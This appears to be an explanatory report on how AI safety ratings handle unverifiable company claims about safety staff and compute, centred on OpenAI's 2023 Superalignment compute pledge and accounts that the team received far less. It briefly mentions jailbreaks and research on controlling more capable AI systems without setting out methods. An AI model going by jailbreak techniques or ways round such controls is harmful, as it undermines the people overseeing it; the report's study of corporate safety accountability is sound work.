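# How AI safety ratings treat company claims about safety staff and compute that nobody outside can check

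## What companies say about safety staff and compute, and what outsiders can check

AI safety ratings are published comparisons of how well AI companies guard against harm from the systems they build. A handful of non-profits and individuals (the raters) produce them, usually as letter grades or percentages, for regulators, investors, campaigners and people choosing an employer. The raters work mostly from documents the companies publish, and sometimes from questionnaires the companies fill in.

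A resourcing claim is a company's statement about the staff, compute or money it gives to safety work. The staff include researchers who study why models misbehave, engineers who build filters and monitors, and testers who try to make a model do something dangerous. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train, run and study AI models. Raters are interested in these claims because a safety policy has little effect without staff and compute to carry it out, and because a chip running a safety experiment cannot train the next product at the same time.

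### Headcounts, compute shares and pledges

The simplest claim about safety resources is a current headcount. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades published about twice a year, the Chinese developer Z.ai said its Safety Center had "10+" technical staff.

A company can also state what share of its compute goes to safety work now or went to it in the past, such as "a tenth of our research compute last year went to safety." Like a headcount, this claim is true or false when the company makes it, even if nobody outside can tell which.

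A pledge is a claim about the future, so it is not yet true or false when a company makes it, and a rater can record only that it exists and how precise it is. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its compute is one example. More recently, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and "technical solutions to AI resilience", with at least the first $1 billion to follow within twelve months of March 2026. OpenAI did not say in its answer how the money would be split between medicine and AI.

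### Why these claims resist checking

"Safety" has no agreed boundary, and Z.ai's answers show how much a headcount can depend on where a company draws it. For the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), Z.ai answered the same question with "20~30", which covered its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Post-training is the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour after its main training run, and much of it is meant to make the model useful. The 2026 figure covered only a Safety Center that works on product protections such as classifiers and the prevention of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions). People may have left, or Z.ai may have reorganised or changed which staff it counted, but an outsider cannot tell which from the two numbers alone.

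Z.ai was the only company to give a number in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no headcount. Anthropic included the group that builds safeguards for its Claude models, Meta included an AI security team, and OpenAI listed a mixture of "subteams and projects" ranging from interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) to tests for dangerous capabilities. Even if all three had given totals, a rater would have been comparing different things.

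Safety headcounts also depend on how companies count staff who split their time between safety and other work. The Future of Life Institute asks for full-time equivalents, a unit in which two half-time workers make one, but it also tells companies to count each person once, under their primary team. Suppose a company has 30 people working full-time on a safety team and 400 engineers elsewhere who each spend a tenth of their week on safety. The company would report 30 if it counted by primary team and 70 if it counted by hours worked. It could also truthfully say that 430 people work on safety.

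Claims about compute are even harder to check than claims about staff. Employees leave some public trace, if only their names on papers, but the record of which jobs ran on which chips stays in a company's internal logs and accounts. Even those logs would not settle everything, because somebody has to label the jobs, and a training run that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests could be labelled as safety or as product development. Outsiders mostly have informal accounts. In a comment under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, the forum post that launched one of the scorecards described below, a reader recalled hearing OpenAI employees complain that the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people, had too much compute while they had too little. This account is second-hand and only compares one team with others, so the team's share of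 the company's total compute could still have been small.

A promised percentage of compute can't be interpreted unless the company states the denominator and the period. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips today, will have 5,000 in two years, and promises safety "10 percent of our compute". That means 100 chips if the denominator is today's stock and 500 if it is the later one. If two-fifths of the chips do research and the rest serve customers, 10 percent of research compute is only 4 percent of all compute. The period matters because a company with a constant stock of chips could give safety nothing for three years and 40 percent in the fourth, and still average 10 percent over the four years.

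Because the companies don't disclose how many safety staff they have, outsiders have tried to count them. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate and wrote that these staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, she counted about 373 people among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. The summary also notes that the count has no stated definition of a safety role, although alignment research (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), content moderation and policy are different jobs. Using all employees as the denominator is not an obvious choice either, because a company that hires a large sales force looks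 less safe even if its safety staff hasn't changed.

Outsiders can count a company's publications more easily than its safety staff. The LessWrong post *How much of AI labs' research is safety* covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and uses a language model to judge from each title whether the work concerned safety. The method takes little work and anyone can repeat it. But it measures what a company chose to publish, so it would mostly miss a large team working on unpublished safeguards and would make a small team that publishes a lot look big.

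Companies control what they disclose, which the Future of Life Institute lists among the limitations of its Index. A rater therefore struggles to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. Many claims about safety staff and compute are unverifiable in the sense that the rater has no way to check them when the grade is due. They may still be true, and someone with access to the company's records might be able to check them quickly.

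### The raters

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies for its July 2026 Index. The experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Company reports were taken as truthful. None of the indicators measures safety staff or compute. The institute asks about safety teams, but not compute, in its survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

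Staffing still affects the grades because the experts decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The first recommendation to OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) was to rebuild "lost safety team capacity". A year later the institute urged xAI to build a substantial safety team and reported finding no evidence of a meaningful one. It made this judgement without a headcount from xAI, which had skipped the survey. Answering is voluntary, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that companies had at first shown little or no interest in taking part.

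Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch alone and stopped maintaining it in September 2025. The site lists actions that AI companies could take to improve safety and scores the companies in percentages. Stein-Perlman (2025) announced the current version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, where he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader challenged him, he replied that the numbers were still much better than nothing. The category closest to resourcing is safety research, which gives companies credit for publishing work on extreme risks and for helping outside researchers with mentoring and deep access to models, but does not measure how many people or chips went into this work.

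SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. SaferAI considers resources narrowly, as a condition for doing a particular job well. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) lists SaferAI's criteria on the search for unknown dangers. One criterion is whether a company's internal testers have adequate methods, including resources, time and access to the model. All five companies listed there scored zero on it. SaferAI does not ask for a company's total safety staff or the share of its compute used for safety.

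In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani uses the AI Pluralism Index to grade whether the people AI affects can influence how companies build and govern it. The index covers participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability, but not safety resources. It is relevant here because Mushkani credits only practices that leave public, auditable traces.

### Three rules and two errors

None of the four raters scores safety headcount or compute share as a separate item. A reviewer who finds "10+" in the evidence still has to decide how to treat it, as would any rater who added such an item. Suppose a company says that 100 people work on safety, and the rater can confirm 40 of them through corroboration, meaning evidence other than the company's own word. How should the rater treat the other 60?

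Under full credit, the rater scores the unverified part of the claim as if it were true and gives the company 100. Under corroboration-only credit, the unverified part scores zero until independent evidence supports it, so the company gets 40. Under discounted credit, the rater counts the unverified part at a fraction of the value it would have if confirmed. If the fraction is one half, the company gets 40 plus half of 60, which is 70.

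In all three cases, credit equals 40 + *w* × 60, where *w* is the weight the rater gives the company's unsupported claims. This weight is 1 for full credit, 0 for corroboration-only credit, and somewhere in between for discounted credit.

The rater can go wrong in two ways. One is to credit a false claim, the other to refuse a true one. How large each error becomes depends on the rule and on facts that the rater does not have:

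| Rule | Credit | If all 100 people exist | If only the confirmed 40 exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 100 | Correct | 60 too many |
| Discounted credit, at one half | 70 | 30 too few | 30 too many |
| Corroboration-only credit | 40 | 60 too few | Correct |

Because ratings compare companies, an error about one company also affects its competitors. Suppose a rival truthfully reports 60 safety staff, of whom the rater can again confirm 40, while the company claiming 100 really has 40. Full credit places that company well above the rival, which has more staff. Half credit for unconfirmed staff narrows the gap to 70 against 50 but leaves the order wrong. Crediting only confirmed staff puts both at 40, which removes the reward for exaggeration. But if the claim of 100 were true, the company would still be credited with only 40 and get nothing for its other 60 staff.

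Stelling and colleagues say their own ratings may contain the same two errors. Because they take each framework at face value, they may overrate a company that makes detailed commitments but follows through poorly, or underrate one that has strong practices but documents them poorly. They argue that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

Each extra person credited by raising the weight *w* increases the possible overcount by one and reduces the possible undercount by one. Only better evidence reduces both. If the rater could confirm 70 of the 100 people, the maximum overcount under full credit and the maximum undercount under corroboration-only credit would both fall from 60 to 30.

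## OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge and what became of it

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge was unusually precise for a claim about resources, since it gave a percentage, a denominator and an end date. It was still ambiguous enough that OpenAI and its former staff have given very different accounts of whether the company kept it.

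### The wording of July 2023

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a post by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, then its head of alignment. They announced that they would lead a new team, Superalignment, with four years to solve the core technical problems of making superintelligent AI follow human intent. They planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work, so the plan depended on compute as well as good researchers.

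OpenAI stated the pledge twice. In the opening paragraph, directly after announcing the team, it promised the compute to "this effort". Further down, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. There it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute". It also said the team's work was in addition to what OpenAI was already doing about misuse, bias and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

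OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the pledge would not grow if the company later bought more chips. But a company can secure compute before it has the chips, for instance by signing a contract for delivery the following year. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much compute it had secured or whether the total included such contracts.

People soon shortened the pledge, and without the words "secured to date" it became a much larger promise. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a tweet in which Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post reported that the mission would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* stayed closer to the original wording,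 with 20 percent of "today's secured computing power".

### Ten months of refused requests

Superalignment lasted about ten months. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour, and rehired him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never returned to work and formally left in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week and explained why in posts on X on 17 May. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quoted his complaint about the company's priorities and noted that Bloomberg had reported the end of the team that day.

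Leike also wrote that over the previous few months "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that it was getting harder to do the research. He is the best single witness to the shortage because he had run the team and put his name to the statement, but he did not say how large the shortage was.

Four days later Fortune published a fuller account, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. All of them said the team never got anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023.

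According to the sources, Superalignment received its compute through OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Researchers who need more between budget meetings can ask for "flex" compute, but the sources said the company's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests, even though the team was far below the promised level. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

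If this account is right, OpenAI never set the pledged chips aside, and the team had to compete for them each quarter with groups whose work brought in revenue. The team still published some research, including experiments from December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

None of the sources said that the team had received its 20 percent, but they disagreed about when its trouble getting compute started. Five said that it got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, and sources also told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. Another said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the first account is right, OpenAI may have meant to keep its promise and lost interest after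 the boardroom fight. The second account implies that OpenAI did not deliver even while Sutskever, who co-wrote the pledge, was chief scientist and sat on the board.

The forum comment that Superalignment had too much compute is compatible with this account, because the team had only about 25 people when it closed and could still have had many chips per person.

### Three schedules for the same 20 percent

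One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20 percent. The team did not know whether to expect 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of it in the fourth.

These schedules are easiest to compare in chip-years, where one chip-year is one chip running for one year. If OpenAI had secured 100 chips by July 2023, the three schedules would give safety the following amounts, taking 2 percent as the starting level in the back-loaded case:

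| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Back-loaded | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Over four years the 100 chips produce 400 chip-years. The first schedule gives safety 80 of those, or a fifth. The other two reach "20 percent" by adding up four annual percentages, so each gives safety only 20 chip-years, which is a fifth of one year's compute but a twentieth of the four-year total. The first schedule, the most generous reading, therefore gives safety four times as much compute as either of the others.

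The timing matters more for a team that existed for only ten months. In that time it should have received about 17 chip-years under the first schedule, 4 under the second and fewer than 2 under the third. The accounts from Kahn's sources rule out the first schedule, at least for the Superalignment team. The third is harder to rule out, because in the first year a company that plans to deliver nearly everything in the last year will look much like one that doesn't plan to deliver at all.

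There is no sign that OpenAI chose the back-loaded schedule. It would have made little sense for this research plan, since the team had four years to finish and would have waited three of them for most of its chips. But it would have been the cheapest way for the company to meet its pledge, because chips lose value as better ones come out, and 14 chips are easier to spare from a fleet of 1,000 than from a fleet of 100.

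### OpenAI's answer to the senators

After these reports, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July with twelve questions about safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps the company was taking, and if not, the actual percentage.

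The senators cited both the original announcement and Kahn's article, but their question left out most of the pledge's qualifications. It did not mention that the 20 percent applied to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or that the pledge covered four years, and it gave the purpose as AI safety in general rather than superintelligence alignment.

OpenAI answered within about two weeks, writing that it had promised AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" over several years. It added that it had never meant the compute for a single team but for "safety efforts happening across our company", and that it was still keeping the promise. Altman made the same point on X. In this passage, OpenAI did not name any team that had received the compute or say how much it had allocated in the first year.

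OpenAI's answer to US lawmakers used the past tense again, "had secured", but few readers could have worked out from it that the 20 percent was a share of the company's stock of chips from the previous summer. Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers’ concerns* named the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, as the respondent and summarized the promise as 20 percent of the company's computing resources.

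Zach Stein-Perlman, the creator of AI Lab Watch, called the reply "straightforward gaslighting", because as far as he knew everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for Superalignment. He also blamed the company for leaving people confused about the difference between a fifth of its compute and a fifth of its July 2023 compute. He later corrected himself, saying that the promise had been for work on superintelligence alignment in general, not for the Superalignment team. He still thought OpenAI had broken the spirit of the pledge. It had refused to give the team the compute or a plan for when it would come, and in his view this was not because other safety work needed the compute. But he accepted that, read literally, the pledge might not oblige OpenAI to give safety any compute before 2027.

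His correction fits the text of the announcement, in which OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI was therefore right to tell the senators that the pledge covered more than one team. But its reply also changed what the compute was for. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and listed the safety of current models as separate, existing work. By 2024 it described the promise as covering "AI safety", which includes that existing work.

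A company could meet the broader promise without reallocating any compute. Suppose it already uses 12 percent of its compute on tests and filters for its current products and 2 percent on superintelligence alignment. Only the 2 percent counts under the 2023 wording, which leaves the company 18 percentage points short of the pledge. Under the 2024 wording both count, so it is 6 points short, and it could close some of that gap by classifying part of its post-training as safety work.

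Even on OpenAI's broader reading of the pledge, it is odd that the Superalignment team fared so badly. OpenAI had called Superalignment its chief bet on the problem, so one would expect the team to get a large part of the compute, or at least to be told which other teams were getting it.

### The 2026 figure of 1 to 2 percent

For almost two years, the public had no figure for the share of compute the team received. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported one in April 2026 in a New Yorker investigation of Altman. Tech Brew summarised their finding as around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

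Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the passage at greater length. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team estimated that it had between 1 and 2 percent "of the company's compute". A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

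If Murati said this, it counts against the idea that OpenAI was quietly following a back-loaded schedule, because an executive who had such a schedule would have told Leike to wait. But the remark comes from a private conversation, and it is unclear from the passage who recalled it.

Some of the New Yorker's four sources may well be among the half-dozen who spoke to Kahn, so the two reports can't be counted as ten separate witnesses. Kahn's sources were anonymous, the New Yorker's are unnamed in the passage, and only a few dozen people knew the team's work closely. The New Yorker's 2026 report is better evidence for the size of the shortfall than for its existence, which Kahn's sources had already described.

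### Why 20 percent and 1 to 2 percent have different denominators

The promised 20 percent was a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. The reported 1 to 2 percent was a share of the company's total compute, presumably at some point while the team existed, and that total was growing. The team got between a twentieth and a tenth of what OpenAI had promised only if the total stayed the same.

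If the fleet grows by a factor of *g*, 20 percent of the original fleet is 20/*g* percent of the new one. Similarly, 1 to 2 percent of the new fleet equals *g* to 2*g* percent of the original.

| Fleet compared with July 2023 | Promised compute as a share of the fleet | 1 to 2 percent of the fleet, as a share of the July 2023 stock |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 20% | 1–2% |
| 2 times | 10% | 2–4% |
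| 4 times | 5% | 4–8% |
| 10 times | 2% | 10–20% |
| 20 times | 1% | 20–40% |

For 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute to be the full amount promised, the company's total compute would have to have grown 10 to 20 times. Growth that large within the team's ten months would have meant doubling every ten to thirteen weeks, which is very hard to believe because a company has to order, install and power the equipment.

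Even if the fleet had only doubled, the team would have had 2 to 4 percent of the July 2023 stock, a tenth to a fifth of the promised level. If the pledge meant 5 percent a year, the team would have been on schedule once the fleet had grown to between 2.5 and 5 times its July 2023 size. Ruling this out from the New Yorker's figure would require an estimate of how fast OpenAI's compute was growing.

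Kahn's 2024 report avoids the problem because his sources compared the team's compute with the stock secured as of July 2023, the same base OpenAI used in its pledge. They gave no exact share, but described it as "never anything close" to 20 percent. His report is therefore more useful for deciding whether the team got 20 percent, even though it is vaguer.

The age of the chips adds another uncertainty, because a team's share of the chips can differ from its share of the computing power. If the team had 2 chips out of 100 and each of the other 98 did three times as much work, its share of the work would be 2 out of 296, or about 0.7 percent. The New Yorker passage does not specify which share its sources meant.

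Supplying old hardware does not in itself break the pledge, because OpenAI had promised part of the compute it had already secured, and by 2024 much of that would have been among its older equipment. A pledge worded like this loses value as the chips age, even if the company delivers every one of them. The New Yorker valued the promised share at potentially more than a billion dollars, but chips worth a billion dollars in 2023 would be worth much less in 2027.

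### Testimony in the Musk trial

The people who know the most about the pledge testified under oath in the spring of 2026, in a lawsuit that wasn't about it. Elon Musk, who helped to found and fund OpenAI, had sued the company, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. The trial opened in Oakland in April. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and the former board member Helen Toner to attack Altman's credibility in cross-examination.

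In the press reports, this testimony touches on safety and on compute, but not on how much compute went to safety. Murati is the witness we would most like to have heard on that question. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her video deposition about a different safety matter. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he had been telling the truth.

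Sutskever testified on 11 May that Superalignment had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He also compared the effect of more computing power to the difference between an ant and a cat, but he was answering the judge's question about OpenAI's progress in general.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI, gave the testimony that came closest to addressing the pledge. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that OpenAI's side asked her in cross-examination whether developing AI takes massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products need it but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her reported answer did not cover how much compute a safety team received. The report would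 also be a weak source for the Superalignment team's history, because it dates the team's end to late 2024, about seven months after it had closed.

Reporters publish only a little of what witnesses say in a three-week trial, so the full transcript may contain a question about the 20 percent that none of them reported. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge adopted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, so the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had looked after its safety work.

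### What could still change before July 2027

The evidence that the Superalignment team never received a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is about as strong as it can be without OpenAI's internal records. Nearly all of the witnesses are anonymous, and many of them probably wanted the team to have more compute, so they may have exaggerated how bad the refusals were. But Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name. When the senators asked, OpenAI could easily have rebutted the story by stating how much compute the team had received, but it argued about who the pledge was for instead.

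Whether OpenAI has already broken the pledge depends on what the compute was meant for. If it was meant for the team, OpenAI can no longer keep the pledge, because it closed the team in May 2024. If it was meant for superintelligence alignment, or for safety work of any kind, OpenAI has until July 2027 to provide it.

In December 2026, with about seven months left, a company that had delivered nothing could still catch up. If it had 100 chips in July 2023, the smaller total of 20 chip-years would take 34 chips running for those seven months. The larger total of 80 chip-years would take 137 chips, more than the entire original stock. But if the company's fleet had since grown tenfold to 1,000 chips, it would need only 3.4 percent of them for the smaller total and 13.7 percent for the larger.

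OpenAI may also have passed the 20 percent mark already, especially under its own broad definition of what counts, but it has not published an allocation that would show this. The little that outsiders have heard about its research on extreme risks is inconsistent. Tech Brew recounts that when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Yet in the same year, OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute a list of its safety subteams and projects.

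If OpenAI announces in July 2027 that it has kept the pledge, outsiders who want to check that claim will need to know at least how much compute it had secured by July 2023, how many chip-years it takes 20 percent to mean, and which work it counted as safety. Raters who score the pledge before then don't have any of this information.

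## Full credit: accepting what companies say about themselves

The AI Safety Index comes close to giving company statements full credit. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, writes that it cannot verify individual company claims, so it "must assume official reports are truthful". It calls this a significant limitation. There are also positive arguments for accepting company statements, but they depend on somebody being able to catch false ones.

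### From company statements to grades

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June and emailed the nine companies a survey of 35 questions. According to Axios, the four that did not reply were Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute's staff then arranged the evidence in grading sheets by company and indicator. They preferred a company's own documents to secondary reporting where possible, but used investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed.

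The seven reviewers received the sheets and the survey answers. Each gave letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged those grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall grade.

A reviewer can therefore disbelieve a company's statement even if the Future of Life Institute's staff recorded it at face value. Readers can't see whether this happened, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Suppose two reviewers accept a company's account of its safety work and give it a B (3.0 points), while a third rejects it and gives a D+ (1.3). The average is 2.43. Three reviewers who partly believed the company could reach the same average with two grades of C+ (2.3) and one of B- (2.7).

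The institute also treats company statements differently across domains. In Risk Assessment, it tells reviewers to focus on "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". This excludes promises, but much of the evidence about implemented work still comes from the companies' own survey answers and from their system cards, the documents they publish about a model and its tests. Company statements matter less in Current Harms, where outside research groups supply the safety benchmarks.

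One of the main findings of the 2026 edition gives some reason to doubt that companies tell the truth about themselves. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". If executives' promises are unreliable because they want their companies to look safe, they have the same motive to exaggerate how many safety staff they already have. But a company can also break a promise it made sincerely, so a rater could agree with the finding and still accept what companies say about the present.

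### The staffing question in successive editions

Besides a headcount, the survey asks companies for the name and mission of each team that works mainly on technical safety research. It also asks them to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, from longer-term research.

The institute used the same survey questions in both of its 2025 editions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, an announcement of the Summer 2025 results, the grades rested on public documents and survey responses then too. The reviewers worried that competition was leading companies to neglect safety or define it too narrowly. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute listed completing the survey as progress for both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither of them gave a safety headcount, however, and the same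 was true six months later:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | "20~30" staff | "10+" staff |
| OpenAI | Seven subteams and projects, no number | Eight subteams and projects, no number |
| Anthropic | Four areas of work "and more", no number | The same four, no number |
| Meta | Did not return the survey | Two teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No published answer to this question | No published answer to this question |
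| xAI | No published answer to this question | Did not return the survey |
| Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey |
| Mistral | Not rated | Did not return the survey |

OpenAI's list grew by one entry, Preparedness. The company had had a team of that name since 2023, so the longer list doesn't mean it hired anyone. Anthropic gave almost the same answer twice.

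Z.ai preferred not to describe its teams' mission in 2025. In 2026 it listed only its Safety Center's product work and reported nobody working on longer-term research. Its "10+" figure also gives a minimum but no maximum, so even a rater who fully believes it has to choose a number to credit.

Full credit also depends on the rater recording the answers correctly. The page with the 2026 staffing answers shows the same reply about late changes to "3.1 Pro", a Google model, under both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute appears to have copied it into OpenAI's column by mistake. The staffing answers are probably right, since they match those in the grading sheet.

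### What a safety team adds to a grade

We can estimate how much credit for a safety team raised a company's score in the Winter 2025 edition. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not published safety frameworks, but Z.ai scored 0.88 points in the safety framework domain and the other two scored 0.55 each. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers acknowledged Z.ai's investment in its safety team and its commitment to inform regulators when tests reveal an unacceptable risk, both of which Z.ai had described in its survey answers.

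The extra 0.33 points in one of six domains raised Z.ai's overall score by about 0.055, to 1.12. Without them, Z.ai would have scored about 1.065 and finished behind Meta, which scored 1.10. The reviewers may have had other reasons for the difference, and some of the credit belongs to the commitment to regulators. But when two companies score this closely, a little credit for an unverified claim can change their order.

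In Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that it had graded Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly higher because of their dedicated safety teams. None of the four companies Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had a safety framework, but the first two got a D- in that category and the other two got an F. Z.ai had stated the size of its team, while Alibaba had not returned the survey. The reviewers apparently rewarded companies for having a team, and Z.ai gained no visible advantage from stating its size.

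Companies' answers about their safety frameworks had no obvious effect on their ranking. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. A rater who scored only these answers, and accepted them in full, would rank Google DeepMind first and OpenAI last of the four. The reviewers gave OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C for the whole domain. They were also judging what the frameworks contain, so their grades don't show that they disbelieved Google DeepMind. Still, the example shows that under full credit a company loses points for being candid about unfinished work.

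The institute does score one narrow kind of resourcing claim in its analysis of whistleblowing policies. One of the 29 items it marks out of ten is whether the people who investigate complaints are independent and have enough expertise and resources. Google received a ten for this item, though its policy isn't public and the institute lists the company survey as the source for Google's marks. Google averaged 5.6 across the whole analysis, and OpenAI, whose policy is public, averaged 5.4.

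These marks are only part of the evidence on governance, where the reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C- and OpenAI a C. The reviewers also had evidence about conduct, including retaliation complaints and employees' dissent over military contracts at Google DeepMind. The institute could therefore credit a company's description of its policy and let the reviewers weigh it against the company's behavior. The reviewers rarely have anything to weigh against a company's claims about safety headcount or compute.

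### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience in October 2025 but set no time frame (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). On 24 March 2026, it promised to grant the first $1 billion within a year.

OpenAI mentioned this pledge in the survey for the Summer 2026 Index, when the Future of Life Institute asked whether the company had a plan to keep AGI (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) controllable, safe and beneficial. The institute's staff also listed the $25 billion pledge in the grading sheet on governance, under an indicator that focuses on legally binding commitments. That entry does not include how much the foundation had paid out.

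A rater who assumes that official reports are truthful only has to believe that the foundation made the pledge. Scoring the pledge as if the foundation had already spent the money assumes more, and the rater would still have to decide how much of the money counts as safety spending. OpenAI told the institute that the work on AI resilience included independent testing, industry standards and foundational safety research. Its example of new standards was a youth AI safety institute launched by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families about media. Beaty reports that the first billion would also support life science and efforts to soften AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. The foundation could keep its promise in full by spending $900 million on those causes and $100 million on making advanced AI safe.

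The foundation would also have to give money away much faster than before. OpenAI's non-profit granted $7.6 million in 2024 and announced another $40.5 million in December 2025. The promised billion is more than 130 times the 2024 figure and about 25 times the December one. The foundation may struggle to find enough good projects that quickly, but it has a stake in OpenAI that the company valued at $130 billion in October 2025. At a billion dollars a year, spending the full $25 billion would take 25 years.

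In December 2026 the foundation still has more than three months to meet its first deadline, so nobody can yet say it has broken the promise. Outsiders should eventually be able to check, because American non-profits have to file public tax returns that report their grants. But these returns arrive late, and when Beaty wrote in March 2026, the latest one covered 2024. A rater who grades OpenAI in the summer of 2027 may still have to rely on the foundation's own account of what it spent.

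### Reasons to take companies at their word

Giving full credit for what companies report applies the same standard to all of them. If a rater decides whose word to trust, a company's reputation or nationality can influence its grade. The Future of Life Institute already tries to avoid this by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, so that they don't judge Chinese companies by the American habit of publishing voluntary commitments. A reviewer who believed Anthropic's list of teams but doubted Z.ai's headcount would need evidence that Z.ai was less honest, and the survey answers alone don't provide any.

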